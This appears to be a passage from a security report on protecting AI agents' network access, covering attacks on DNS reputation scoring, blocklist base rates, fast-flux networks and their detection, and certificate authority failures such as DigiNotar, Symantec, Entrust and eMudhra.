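The detection rates above mostly describe attackers who weren't trying to fool the scoring system. *Practical Attacks Against DNS Reputation Systems* (Galloway, Karakolios and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when they do try. Security companies keep their scoring systems secret, so the researchers built an open one with 43 features from 17 earlier studies. They trained it on popular sites, the sites of small businesses in a telephone directory, and malicious domains from a security company. The system caught 99.1% of malicious domains and wrongly flagged 1.3% of good ones. The researchers then took malicious domains it had caught, 200 for each experiment, and changed one family of features at a time.

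Popularity was the biggest weakness. The system gave it more weight than any other family, and a rank among the 500,000 most popular sites was enough to get every malicious domain through. The team showed that an attacker could fake such a rank in two weeks for about $10, even in a ranking designed to resist manipulation. Cisco and Cloudflare, whose data feed into that ranking, replied that they already knew about the problem.

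Changing only one of the other feature families helped an attacker less. Imitating connections to reputable infrastructure was free but got only 10% of domains through, and paying for a longer registration got 4% to 6% through. A domain's age was harder to influence, since nobody can speed it up, but older domains scored only slightly better. The domain's name had little effect on the score, and none of the features was both hard to fake and decisive.

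Weak manipulations became much more effective in combination. Two manipulations each got at most 10% of domains past the system, but together they got 60% past it. Another pair got 92% past it.

With the vendor's cooperation, Galloway and colleagues then tested a leading commercial system that used expert-written rules instead of a trained model. Only some of the earlier results carried over. Imitating the hosting addresses of reputable sites did not work, and faking popularity worked only in combination with another signal. However, the commercial system also gave credit for a signal that the open one had not used, based on a domain's name servers (the machines that answer DNS queries about it). This signal was easy to fake, and the vendor confirmed the weakness. Evasion cost about $15 per domain and took a day, or $10 in total and took two weeks. The team reports a 100% success rate but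 tested only a handful of domains, so the result shows that evasion is possible and cheap, but not how often it would succeed.

Outsiders can also use such weaknesses to make a good domain look bad, as the spam blocklist experiments showed for mail servers. Galloway and colleagues consider rarely visited domains with short registrations the most vulnerable. Many security companies use the same sources, so one company's false accusation may spread to several others.

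One defence is to remove the features that are easiest to fake. The team retrained its system without each family of features in turn, then measured its accuracy and how well two popularity attacks worked against it, one that reached the top million sites and another that reached the top 500,000.

| Features removed | Bad domains caught | Good domains flagged | Top-million attack succeeds | Top-500,000 attack succeeds |
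|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 1.3% | 2% | 100% |
| Popularity | 94.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Registration | 97.9% | 9.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Domains on shared addresses | 97.3% | 3.3% | 2% | 100% |
| Name | 97.8% | 2.8% | 50% | 100% |

Removing the popularity data stops both attacks but makes false positives about five times as common. Removing the registration data increases false positives even more, and even the weaker popularity attack then gets every domain through, presumably because the system relies more on popularity.

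To address the name-server weakness, Galloway and colleagues recommend giving credit only for current connections that the scoring system has verified. They also suggest adversarial training, in which the defender manipulates malicious domains as an attacker would, labels them as malicious and adds them to the training data. They warn that many successful attacks could distort a retrained system and increase its false positives.

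Deniz and colleagues tried adversarial training on MANTIS. They also argue that Galloway and colleagues may have exaggerated the popularity attack by using popularity both as a feature and to select good domains for training. MANTIS uses rankings to select many of its good examples but not as a feature, so a false rank does not directly improve a domain's score. The team therefore tested only two attacks, both on infrastructure. One was the imitation method from the earlier study. The other assumed a stronger attacker with many domains and a substitute model to practise on.

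MANTIS became less accurate as the share of manipulated domains rose, but it was still more than 90% accurate when that share reached 15%. After adversarial training, it performed almost as well as it had without any attack.

The first of these results is weaker than it sounds, because it covers all the domains in the test. A system that misjudged every manipulated domain and no others would still be 85% accurate, so the system may have misjudged many of the manipulated domains. The result after adversarial training is more encouraging, though it applies to kinds of attack the system had seen in training. Deniz and colleagues also expect long histories and high query counts to be hard to fake, but they did not test this.

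They also rebuilt the earlier study's system and ran it on their own data, where it wrongly flagged 8.7% of good domains, compared with 1.3% in the original study. Some of the difference may come from the rebuilding, but an operator still shouldn't assume that a published error rate will hold for the sites its own agent visits.

### When most blocks are mistakes

When malicious domains are rare, even a scorer with a low false positive rate can block mostly legitimate ones. Suppose an agent tries to contact 10,000 unfamiliar domains, of which 10 are malicious, and the scorer catches 95% of malicious domains and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. On average, it blocks 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 malicious domains and 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100 legitimate ones, so about 91% of its blocks are mistakes.

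More generally, let p be the share of domains that are malicious (the base rate), r the share of malicious domains that the scorer catches, and f its false positive rate. Then

share of blocks that are mistakes = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + rp].

The operator can lower f by moving the threshold, but this also lowers r. The next table compares the scorer in the example with the two MANTIS settings at four base rates. The first base rate comes from the example, and the other three are measured shares of malicious domains. Deniz and colleagues found the second in ordinary DNS data and the fourth near bad hosts, and Galloway and colleagues observed the third in DNS traffic.

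| Malicious share of domains | r = 95%, f = 1% | r = 95.6%, f = 0.5% | r = 86.9%, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% mistakes | 84% mistakes | 53% mistakes |
| 0.2% | 84% | 72% | 36% |
| 0.8% | 57% | 39% | 12% |
| 6.3% | 14% | 7% | 2% |

Even at the strictest setting, more than half of the blocks are mistakes when one domain in a thousand is malicious. Published results can look much better because malicious domains are more common in the test data. Deniz and colleagues report that about 99% of the domains MANTIS flagged in testing at a 0.5% false positive rate were malicious, but around 30% of all the domains in those tests were malicious. At a base rate of 0.1%, only about 16% of the flagged domains would be malicious. MANTIS partly avoids this problem by building its daily blocklist from the surroundings of known malicious domains, where the base rate is much higher.

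The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the example with 10 malicious domains, moving from the 0.5% setting to the 0.1% setting wrongly blocks about 40 fewer good sites and lets through about 0.9 more malicious ones. The 0.1% setting is worthwhile only if contact with a malicious domain does less damage than wrongly blocking about 46 good sites. That may well be true for an agent that collects recipes and has no access to private data, but it is unlikely for one that handles a company's payroll.

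These calculations assume that malicious domains evade the scorer no more often than those in the tests did. But an attacker who wants an agent to send data somewhere can prepare the destination in advance. If this halved the catch rate in the first example, the scorer would stop fewer than five of the 10 malicious domains and still block 100 good ones. The false positives would also be systematic. A small clinic with bad neighbours might be blocked for every agent whose operator used the same scorer, for as long as the neighbours stayed.

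An operator could follow the advice of Antonakakis and colleagues and treat a low score as one piece of evidence. The agent might still read a low-scoring site but not send it any data, or it might ask the user first. If it asked, the first example would produce about 109 requests, roughly 100 of them false alarms. A user who sees ten false alarms for every real threat may soon approve every request without looking.

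## Fast-flux networks

Attackers who abandon a listed domain also lose every link that led to it. With fast flux, attackers keep the domain and rapidly change the IP addresses behind it, so blocking any one address achieves little. The technique is nearly 20 years old, but on 3 April 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued a joint advisory calling it a threat to national security. CISA (2025), the US civilian cyber security agency and one of the six, announced the advisory as a warning to organisations, internet providers and security companies.

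### Single and double flux

The NSA's advisory *Fast Flux* (2025) describes two variants. In single flux, a domain has many IP addresses, and DNS returns a few of them at a time, changing the selection periodically. The addresses usually belong to machines that criminals have infected with malware. Each machine relays visitors' requests to a hidden server and sends back the answers. If a defender blocks one machine, visitors can still reach the site through the others. The hidden server's own address never appears in DNS.

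In double flux, the attacker also keeps changing the name servers that answer queries about the domain, so defenders can't cut it off by shutting down one name server either.

According to the NSA, a typical fast-flux domain may change its address every three to five minutes. At one new address every five minutes, it uses up to 288 addresses a day. Suppose a provider publishes a new blocklist every 15 minutes that includes every address seen so far. Only the current address is still in use, and it has at most five minutes left. The list therefore blocks the domain at most a third of the time, and about a sixth of the time on average. If the provider needs more than five minutes to confirm that an address is bad, the list blocks nothing.

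This calculation assumes that services never reuse an address, but real ones do. In *On the Move*, Godinho tracked one double-flux service through 2024 for the security company Bitsight and found 193 domains and 2,960 addresses. The average domain used 151 addresses over the year, and the busiest used 1,582. Each address served seven domains on average, so old entries on an address blocklist can still block part of the service. However, most of the addresses appeared to belong to home internet connections, and internet providers often reassign those addresses, so an old entry may block a household that had nothing to do with the attack.

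### From Storm to subscription services

In July 2007, the Honeynet Project, a security research group, published the first detailed description of fast flux, which Spitzner (2007) announced to a mailing list for network operators in *Announcing new KYE paper*. On the same day, Dark Reading's *Attackers Hide in Fast Flux* (2007) reported that the criminals behind two well-known malware families, Storm and Warezov, had adopted the technique within the past few months.

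In one of the first measurements, *Measuring and Detecting Fast-Flux Service Networks* (Holz, Gorecki and colleagues, 2008), researchers looked up 33 fast-flux domains every five minutes for seven weeks in the summer of 2007 and saw 18,214 IP addresses. Another domain, which distributed Storm, returned more than 50,000 in four weeks. The researchers also classified 29.7% of 7,389 domain names from spam emails as fast flux, but that share counts subdomains separately, and the 2,197 fast-flux names belonged to only 563 registered domains.

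Konte, Feamster and Jung, in *Fast Flux Service Networks*, monitored domains from spam for about four weeks in early 2008. They found 384 domains whose DNS records changed, belonging to 21 scam campaigns and using 9,521 addresses. For 310 of them, the addresses of both the site and its name servers changed, which roughly matches the NSA's definition of double flux. But only three campaigns had large pools of addresses, and the largest pool, with 9,448, contained nearly all the addresses in the other two. The other 18 campaigns used at most 15 addresses each, few enough that an ordinary address blocklist could have blocked them.

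More recent users include the Hive and Nefilim ransomware groups, which encrypt victims' files and demand payment. The NSA also names Gamaredon, a Russian hacking group that uses fast flux to limit the effect of address blocking. Many others rent the technique from "bulletproof" hosting companies, which ignore complaints and police requests. One company advertised on a criminal forum that it would keep its customers off Spamhaus's blocklists. It puts dummy machines in front of each customer's server, so people report only the dummies, and Spamhaus lists only those. The customer's own address keeps a clean reputation because outsiders never see it.

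Renting fast flux is cheap. Godinho found four easily accessible hosting services that advertised it in 2024, with prices starting in the low hundreds of dollars per domain, and others that charged $200 to $700 a month. *Silent Push Tracks a Mass Phishing Operation Through Fast Flux* (Kelly, 2026) describes how the security company Silent Push bought a subscription to study a service from the inside. The company used what it learned to find thousands of live phishing domains, including those of a large campaign that imitated Canadian banks. Silent Push sells fast-flux detection, so it benefits if the threat looks serious, but the prices Godinho collected also suggest a working market.

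### Why delivery networks look similar

The NSA recommends looking for several signs of fast flux in DNS and network traffic. A domain may cycle through tens or hundreds of addresses a day, in locations with no sensible connection. Its DNS records may have an unusually short time to live (TTL), which is how long a computer may reuse an answer before asking again. Machines on the defender's network may contact many different addresses in a short time. The NSA also suggests combining these signs with lists of known fast-flux domains and reports of phishing.

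A content delivery network (CDN), such as Akamai's, can produce several of the same signs. It also answers for one name with many addresses, and it uses short TTLs so that it can quickly steer visitors away from a failed or overloaded server. In an example from Holz and colleagues, Akamai's records for a computer magazine's images were valid for 20 seconds, while those of a fast-flux domain from a spam email were valid for 600, so by TTL the legitimate site looks more suspicious.

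A short TTL alone is a poor sign of fast flux. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* reports that 25.8% of phishing domains had a TTL below one hour, possibly to allow fast flux. But in 2007 Holz and colleagues measured TTLs of half an hour or less at about 43% of popular sites, so the phishing figure is weak evidence of how common fast flux is.

The number of separate networks works better. A CDN chooses where to put its servers and sends each visitor to a nearby one, so an observer in one place sees few networks. Criminals have to use whatever machines their malware has infected. Holz and colleagues turned this into a score. Let *a* be the number of different addresses that DNS returns over two lookups, and *n* the number of independently run networks those addresses belong to. Then

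flux score = 1.32*a* + 18.54*n*,

and a domain counts as fast flux if its score exceeds 142.38. Eight addresses in eight different networks are enough, whereas a site with all its addresses in one network would need 94 of them. The team fitted the weights to 128 confirmed fast-flux domains and 5,803 legitimate ones, and the score classified 99.98% of them correctly in cross-validation, where each domain is tested on a model that was not trained on it.

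The legitimate domains came from a web directory and a list of the 500 most popular sites, which left out some of the more unusual internet services. After the 2025 advisory, the data company DomainTools applied the same formula to a live stream of DNS changes. Its *Finding Fast Flux Fully Qualified Domain Names Using the SIE DNS Changes* lists some names that passed the threshold on a single lookup. The next table compares the scores of two of them with those of the two examples from 2007.

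| Name | Addresses | Networks | Flux score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magazine images on Akamai, 2007 | 2 | 1 | 21.2 |
| Fast-flux domain from spam, 2007 | 5 | 4 | 80.8 |
| opencdnmsdl3.jomodns.com, 2025 | 10 | 7 | 143.0 |
| x9.seed.bitcoin.wiz.biz, 2025 | 21 | 21 | 417.1 |

The spam domain falls short after one lookup and would need a second to reach at least seven networks. The highest-scoring name probably helps cryptocurrency software find other computers to connect to. Volunteers worldwide run these computers, often at home, so their addresses are as scattered as those of infected machines. The other name from 2025 appears to belong to a CDN and only just passes. DomainTools declined to classify any of the names as good or bad, and suggests checking whether a name also appears in reports of spam, phishing or malware.

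### What an exemption for delivery networks costs

The NSA advises defenders to make reasonable efforts to avoid blocking legitimate sites, such as allowlisting the CDNs they expect to see. The DomainTools script, for example, skips more than 30 name patterns, including those for Akamai, Cloudflare and github.io, before it calculates any fast-flux score.

Exemptions of this kind seem to prevent most complaints. *Indicator of Benignity* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied six years of false-positive reports at a large security company whose products protect more than 65,000 organisations. The company exempts popular domains and known CDNs and web hosts. Its fast-flux detector flags about 43 new domains a day, or roughly 94,000 over six years if that rate was constant. Customers disputed only 40 of the detector's decisions, and the company agreed with them in 39 cases.

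That is far fewer than one complaint per thousand detections, but the true number of errors is probably higher. Customers may not notice that a site is blocked, or may unblock it themselves without reporting it. Half of the study's false-positive reports, across all detectors, arrived more than 120 days after the detection. Complaints also don't measure how many fast-flux domains the detector misses. The company finds about 1.6 million malicious domains a day, so its fast-flux detector contributes almost none of them. Either fast flux is now rare compared with other kinds of abuse, or the detector catches only the most obvious cases. Silent Push's thousands of domains make the second explanation hard to dismiss.

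Exemptions also help attackers, because many of the exempted services are open to anyone, including github.io, where anyone can publish a page. The DomainTools article says its writer had assumed that fast flux had fallen out of use because criminals could use free reverse proxies. These are legitimate services that sit between visitors and a hidden server, much as the infected machines do. An attacker who moves behind an exempted service no longer needs fast flux and no longer shows signs of it. This already happens. One of the reports that the NSA cites on Gamaredon is about the abuse of a Cloudflare service.

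Defenders can limit the risk of exempting a network by exempting it only from the fast-flux test. At the company that Liu and colleagues studied, some detectors can still raise an alert about an exempted domain, for instance when criminals have broken into a website there. An operator who instead copied the whole list of exempted networks into an agent's allowlist would let the agent contact every site they host. The fact that a CDN's addresses normally change often is no reason to trust its customers. Liu and colleagues give the example of weebly.com, a popular web host where attackers put malicious pages on subdomains.

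### Blocking the name instead

Fast flux is vulnerable because the domain has to stay the same for victims to find the site. Kelly calls the domain the only durable point of failure. If a defender blocks it, the number of addresses behind it doesn't matter. Holz and colleagues had proposed blocking domains in 2008, suggesting that their score could be used to build a blocklist for internet providers and spam filters.

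The NSA recommends that organisations do this through protective DNS, a service that filters their DNS lookups. The service can block a malicious domain or point it to a server that the defenders control (a "sinkhole"), which shows them which machines tried to connect and may therefore be infected. The provider is also well placed to detect fast flux, because it handles lookups from many customers and can see a domain's addresses change, whereas a single lookup returns only a few of them.

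The NSA warns that some protective DNS providers may not detect fast flux and tells organisations to ask theirs whether it does. The NSA provides free protective DNS to US defence contractors, and CISA runs a service for civilian federal agencies. New Zealand's national cyber security centre supplies a feed of threat data, but NCSC NZ's *Joint Guidance* commits it to adding signs of fast flux only "if they become available".

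Kelly objects that domain blocking is slow because it depends on registrars, registries or courts, and because the defender has to know every domain an operation uses. The first point applies to removing a domain from the internet, but an operator who filters its own DNS traffic can block a domain as soon as it learns of it, without anyone's permission. This can matter a good deal, since *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* found that phishing domains stayed reachable for an average of 11.5 days after a blocklist detected them.

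Kelly's second point is harder to answer. Of the 384 domains that Konte and colleagues monitored, 113 never appeared on the domain blocklist they checked, and another 138 appeared only after the team first saw them in use. The team had excluded sites that were already unreachable, so the sample may have favoured domains that defenders had missed. More recent delays are also long, with a median of 16.3 days to detect domains that phishers registered themselves, although attackers may have left some of these domains unused at first. The NSA reports that most malicious activity on fast-flux domains occurs within a few days of their first use, so it urges organisations to share their findings early through industry groups and government exchanges.

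Detection can be much faster when defenders already know the service behind a domain. Godinho monitored the name servers and addresses of the service he had tracked, and in February 2025 he found a new phishing domain two days after its registration. The method works only if a service's customers share machines. According to the NSA, one hosting company already advertises a separate pool of addresses for each customer, which would make the customers' domains harder to connect.

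### Fast flux and an agent's allowlist

All these difficulties come from having to recognise a bad domain or address. An operator who gives an agent an allowlist of domains doesn't have to recognise bad ones, because any domain that isn't on the list is blocked, whether it has one address or 1,582, and even if nobody has ever reported it.

The same applies if the agent's machine is already infected. The NSA explains that malware has to "call home" for instructions and that attackers use fast flux to keep this connection open. An allowlist of domains can cut this connection, provided the machine can't get around the list by connecting directly to an IP address or using a different DNS server. The operator therefore needs to enforce the list outside the agent's control, for example by sending all its traffic through a proxy that checks each domain name.

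An allowlist of addresses would work much less well, because the permitted sites may themselves be on a CDN. If their addresses changed, the agent would lose access to them. The operator could permit all of the CDN's addresses, but the agent could then also connect to the CDN's other customers.

Agents that have to visit unfamiliar sites can't rely on a short allowlist, so fast flux remains a problem for them. They could be blocked from connecting to home internet addresses, which agents seldom need to contact. A list of these addresses doesn't need updating each time attackers switch machines, because it covers whole ranges whether or not anyone has misused them. In Konte and colleagues' data, 79% of the addresses behind fast-flux sites were on a combined Spamhaus list both before and after the team saw them in use. That list included home ranges that should not send mail directly. Godinho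 could link 1,976 of the 2,960 addresses in his study to an organisation, and 94% of those belonged to telecommunications companies.

Neither study tested such a block on outgoing web requests. The block would also stop an agent from reaching legitimate services that people run from home, such as the cryptocurrency computers DomainTools found, and it would miss any fast-flux service that uses rented servers.

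## Certificate authority failures

An allowlist of domains protects an agent only if the machine that answers to a permitted name belongs to that name's owner. Anyone who controls part of the network between them, such as an internet provider or a government, can redirect the agent's traffic to their own machine. Certificates are meant to expose this substitution. They depend on another allowlist, the lists of trusted certificate authorities that browsers and operating systems keep. Browsers and operating systems reject any certificate that doesn't trace back to a listed authority.

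### What a certificate proves

To get a certificate, the owner of example.com creates a private key and a matching public key and sends the public key to a certificate authority. The authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, for instance by asking them to add a particular file to the website or a DNS record. It then signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to example.com. When a browser connects, the site proves that it holds the private key, and the browser checks the authority's signature.

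A chain of certificates usually connects that signature to the browser's list. The authority's root certificate is on the list, and the authority uses the root's key to sign intermediate certificates. It then uses the intermediates' keys to sign sites' certificates. The browser accepts a site if every signature in the chain is valid and the chain ends at a listed root.

If the authority did its job, a valid certificate proves that whoever controlled the domain at the time of the check requested the certificate, and that the server holds the matching key. Some certificates also confirm an organisation's legal name. None is evidence of good conduct, and a certificate can stay valid after the domain has changed hands. A criminal who registers a domain can get a certificate for it on the same terms as a bank. At the end of 2020, the Anti-Phishing Working Group reported that 84% of phishing sites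 used HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's protocol, which works without a browser warning only if the certificate is valid. A rule that let an agent contact any site with a valid certificate would have let it contact most phishing sites.

Authorities have sometimes overstepped this limit in their advertising. According to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*, VeriSign, the first company to issue website certificates, promoted its seal as a sign that customers could "trust the link, trust the site, and trust the transaction".

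The list also has a structural weakness, because any authority on it can issue a certificate for any domain. A Dutch authority can sign a certificate for google.com, and browsers will accept it unless they make a further check. Each added authority is therefore a risk to every site, including sites that have never dealt with it. In September 2011 Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had 54 authorities on its list. If each had an independent 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. The 1% is only an assumption, but a long list remains exposed even when its members are carefully selected.

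A domain's owner can publish a DNS record naming the authorities allowed to issue certificates for the domain. But the issuing authority itself checks this record, so the record doesn't stop an intruder who has taken over the authority's systems.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries. It sold website certificates, electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and certificates for the Dutch government's online services. In 2011 an intruder gained control of all eight servers that ran its certificate authorities. DigiNotar hired the security company Fox-IT, whose chief executive published first findings within a week in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011). *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) gave the full account a year later.

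The intruder entered the network on 17 June and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, after staff restored a broken automatic test that compared the certificates issued with the office's records. Over the next ten days the company revoked 333 certificates in four rounds. By the end of July it believed it had contained the problem, and it made no public announcement.

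The intruder had created 26 certificates covering Google's subdomains, and DigiNotar missed at least one of them. From 4 August, someone used it on a large scale to intercept traffic to Google in Iran. On 28 August an Iranian Gmail user posted on a Google help forum about a warning from the Chrome browser. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next evening, 50 days after it was created and 41 days after the company learned of the breach.

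Chrome showed a warning because Google had built in an extra check, known as pinning, that accepts certificates for Google's own sites only from the authorities those sites use. Browsers without this check would have accepted the certificate.

Fox-IT could estimate the number of victims because many browsers checked with the issuing authority whether a certificate was still valid. DigiNotar's logs recorded these checks on the Google certificate from 298,140 IP addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Most of the others sampled were proxies and similar relays, so the attack was aimed almost entirely at people in Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues treat the address count as a very rough guide to the number of people affected, since several users can share an address and some older browsers never made these checks. Prins warned that the attackers could also have captured login cookies, which would have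 let them back into a mailbox after the interception ended.

These queries also exposed a flaw in how authorities reported the status of their own certificates. When a browser asked about a certificate missing from DigiNotar's records, the company's server returned "good", as the technical standard then allowed. The server worked as a blocklist, rejecting only certificates that someone had already reported. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed it to an allowlist that approved only certificates the company knew to be valid. This revoked every unknown certificate, including any that investigators never found.

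Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates under 53 names, including those of Facebook, Skype and the CIA. Hoogstraaten and colleagues describe this list as incomplete. DigiNotar kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and someone had tampered with them, so the absence of suspicious entries could not rule out unauthorized activity. Nobody could be sure which of the company's certificates were genuine, so browser makers had to stop trusting all of them.

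DigiNotar's basic security was poor. Prins found outdated software on the public web servers, no antivirus protection on the machines he examined, and a single weak password that gave access to every certificate authority server. These servers were in a very well protected room, but strong evidence suggested that they were accessible from the management network. An outside firm had regularly tested and audited DigiNotar's security, but these faults evidently remained.

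DigiNotar's parent company, VASCO, first told investors to expect a minimal effect on the certificate business. On 3 September the Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, took over the company's operations and announced that it could no longer guarantee the security of government websites. IEEE Spectrum cites a report that the government told its 17 million citizens to go back to pen and paper when dealing with it. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

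DigiNotar was a small company, but one country's public services had come to depend on it. The government's certificates were not revoked until 28 September, more than three weeks after the government publicly disowned them. When DigiNotar's administrators revoked most of the rest on 1 November, they exempted those of the tax administration, which had taken extra precautions and accepted the remaining risk.

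### How public logs expose a false certificate

Soon after the breach, Mozilla told the authorities on its list to look for intruders and report back by 16 September. This still relied on the authorities to report on themselves. Engineers at Google worked on Certificate Transparency, a remedy that did not depend on self-reporting, and the IETF published it as an experimental standard in 2013.

Before an authority issues a certificate, it sends a draft to at least two public logs run by different organisations. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, which commits the log's operator to publishing the entry within a fixed time, typically 24 hours. The authority includes these timestamps in the finished certificate. A browser that enforces the system refuses any certificate with too few timestamps.

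Each log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree so that others can detect if its operator deletes one. The log computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each entry, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and continues upward until a single hash represents the whole log. It signs and publishes this top hash, which would change if any entry were altered. To prove that the log contains a certificate, the operator supplies one neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, or about log₂ *n* hashes for *n* entries. A log with a billion certificates requires about 30. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

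Domain owners, or monitoring services working for them, then search the logs. If a certificate for google.com appears that Google never requested, Google can ask the authority to revoke it and browser makers to block it.

Every browser that enforces this system would have rejected the Google certificate unless DigiNotar's intruder had submitted it to the logs. If he had submitted it, Google could have found it there within about a day instead of seven weeks.

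The logs can't prevent an authority from issuing a false certificate, and they accept false certificates too. An attacker can use one until somebody notices the entry and browsers block it. Google watches the logs for its own names, but a small clinic probably doesn't, so a false certificate for its site might go unnoticed for months. The logs also don't stop phishing sites that use correct certificates for their own domains, and they protect only people whose software requires the logs' timestamps.

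### Removing an authority that many sites use

The logs can reveal misconduct, but only those who maintain the lists can punish it. Symantec, which owned the VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL brands, was the first very large authority to lose its place. In January 2017 the independent researcher Andrew Ayer found suspicious Symantec certificates in the public logs. Böck (2017) reported in *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates* that some were for domains whose owners had not requested them. According to gHacks' *Google*, Google's main complaint was that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight.

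Google took until the autumn of 2018 to remove Symantec from Chrome. Its *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) describes a significant debate and a need to allow reasonable time for the transition. According to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, Chrome 65 rejected certificates issued after 1 December 2017, and Chrome 66, released in April 2018, rejected those issued before June 2016. Google considered this older group the most dangerous and had first proposed to reject it in August 2017, so the compromise kept these certificates in use for about eight more months. Chrome 70 would reject the rest, according to eWeek's *Google Sets Deadline to Replace Symantec Website Certificates*.

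The delay protected people who had done nothing wrong. In April 2018, Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* warned site owners that their sites would break in the major browsers unless they replaced their certificates. Browser makers also have a commercial reason to hesitate, since a browser that distrusts a certificate authority on its own shows warnings on sites that still work in competing browsers. Mail services would face a similar problem if they wanted to stop using Spamhaus.

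Google treated Entrust more gently in one respect. *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* (Dickson, 2024) announced that Chrome would reject Entrust's new certificates but accept existing ones until they expired. An authority writes the issue date into each certificate and could backdate it to escape such a rule, so Chrome uses the earliest timestamp from the public logs, which the authority doesn't control. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) records that the company postponed the start of the rule to 12 November 2024 to match a Chrome release. Apple's and Mozilla's cut-off dates followed later that month, according to DigiCert, a competitor of Entrust that had bought Symantec's certificate business.

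Chrome used the same method in 2025 against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) gives compliance failures and broken promises to improve as the reasons. It also says site owners could delay the change by getting a new certificate just before the deadline.

In the latest case, a researcher known as Wayne reported on 17 October 2026 that eMudhra, an Indian authority, had generated the keys of eight intermediate certificates with almost no randomness, so anyone could work out the private keys and impersonate any website. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that Chrome blocked the affected keys through a list it can update without releasing a new version of the browser. Chrome then removed the root above those keys. For eMudhra's other root,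 Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* sets a cut-off date like Entrust's, because eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the danger was limited to the known keys.

In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (3 December 2026), Google also announced that it intends Chrome to stop trusting all authorities' ECDSA P-256 keys, a widely used type, as part of a faster move to newer cryptography. This removal is unrelated to the authorities' conduct. The table compares how Chrome has handled each case.

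| Case | Announced | New certificates | Certificates already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec | September 2017 | Rejected if issued after 1 December 2017 | Rejected in stages in April and autumn 2018 |
| Entrust | June 2024 | Rejected if first logged after 11 November 2024 | Accepted until they expire |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | May 2025 | Rejected if first logged after 31 July 2025 | Accepted until they expire |
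| eMudhra, exposed keys | October 2026 | Rejected at once | Rejected at once |
| eMudhra, other root | November 2026 | Rejected if first logged after 16 November 2026 | Accepted until they expire |
| P-256 keys of all authorities | December 2026 | Rejected from 15 March 2027 | Rejected from 15 March 2027 |

Chrome's developers have acted quickly when they knew that attackers could forge certificates, and slowly when an authority had merely become less credible. In the slower cases, existing certificates can remain acceptable long after the decision. Because certificates could last up to 398 days, an Entrust certificate logged on the last permitted day could remain acceptable until mid-December 2025. This period will soon be much shorter. Rivera, Nelson and Smith note in *Upcoming PKI and Browser Root Store Changes* that the maximum lifetime is due to fall to 47 days by March 2029. Site owners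 will then have to automate their renewals, which should also make it easier to switch authorities.

### Has the threat of removal improved conduct?

Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar in 2011 after an attack on roughly 300,000 addresses. They now act on much weaker grounds, and stopped trusting Entrust without any known attack on users. Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* quotes Entrust's chief executive telling customers that the events had "no security implications". Google objected to late and incomplete incident reports, deliberate violations of the industry's rules and broken commitments. An authority can therefore lose much of its business for careless administration, so it has a strong reason to fix small faults before an attacker finds a large one.

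Mozilla's experience partly fits this account. In its March update to the industry, Mozilla (2026) observed that compliance incidents used to come from errors in manual procedures and now come from how authorities design and configure their automated systems. This suggests that authorities have replaced some careless routines, but it doesn't show that they make fewer mistakes overall. The number of root removals is also a poor measure of mistakes, because browsers also retire old roots that authorities no longer need. Mozilla reported 13 root removals in the same update, but only one cut-off date like the one Entrust received.

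The threat works slowly, however. In its case against Entrust, Chrome cited more than six years of similar responses to incidents. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI*, a commentary on the 2025 removals, describes them as another example of authorities failing to learn. The threat may also weaken when it is most needed. Mozilla asked eMudhra on 20 October to answer a list of questions within 24 hours and was still waiting on 23 October, according to the anoni.net community's *Aftermath of the eMudhra weak private keys, and macOS command-line tools* (2026). Two days later, eMudhra announced that it was leaving the business. A company that is leaving has less reason to protect its reputation, although eMudhra still wanted time to move its customers and appointed an outside reviewer.

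eMudhra's weak keys were also discovered late, 18 months after they became public in April 2025. Within an hour of Wayne's report, Chrome's staff had tested every authority certificate that Chrome trusts for weak keys, and found no others of known types. The same test could presumably have caught eMudhra's keys as soon as they were public, but the industry's commonly used tools did not check for this fault.

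Audits had not caught it either. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) acknowledges that traditional audit reports give only limited information about an authority's controls and how auditors tested them. Mozilla will require more detailed reports for audit periods starting from July 2027, almost 16 years after DigiNotar's failure.

Customers bore some of the consequences of eMudhra's mistake. About 30,800 certificates under the removed root belonged to a single group of customers in the United States. They switched to certificates from eMudhra's other root, and within weeks Chrome announced that it would reject new certificates from that root too. Firefox users reported that two Indian government sites no longer loaded, and Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* links their reports to the incident.

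Removing one certificate authority can also make another harder to remove. DigiCert was already an important authority when it took over Symantec's business, and the takeover added many more sites that would break without it. Browser makers can credibly threaten a company of eMudhra's size with immediate removal, but they would probably have to negotiate with the largest authorities, as they did with Symantec.

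### Software outside the browser

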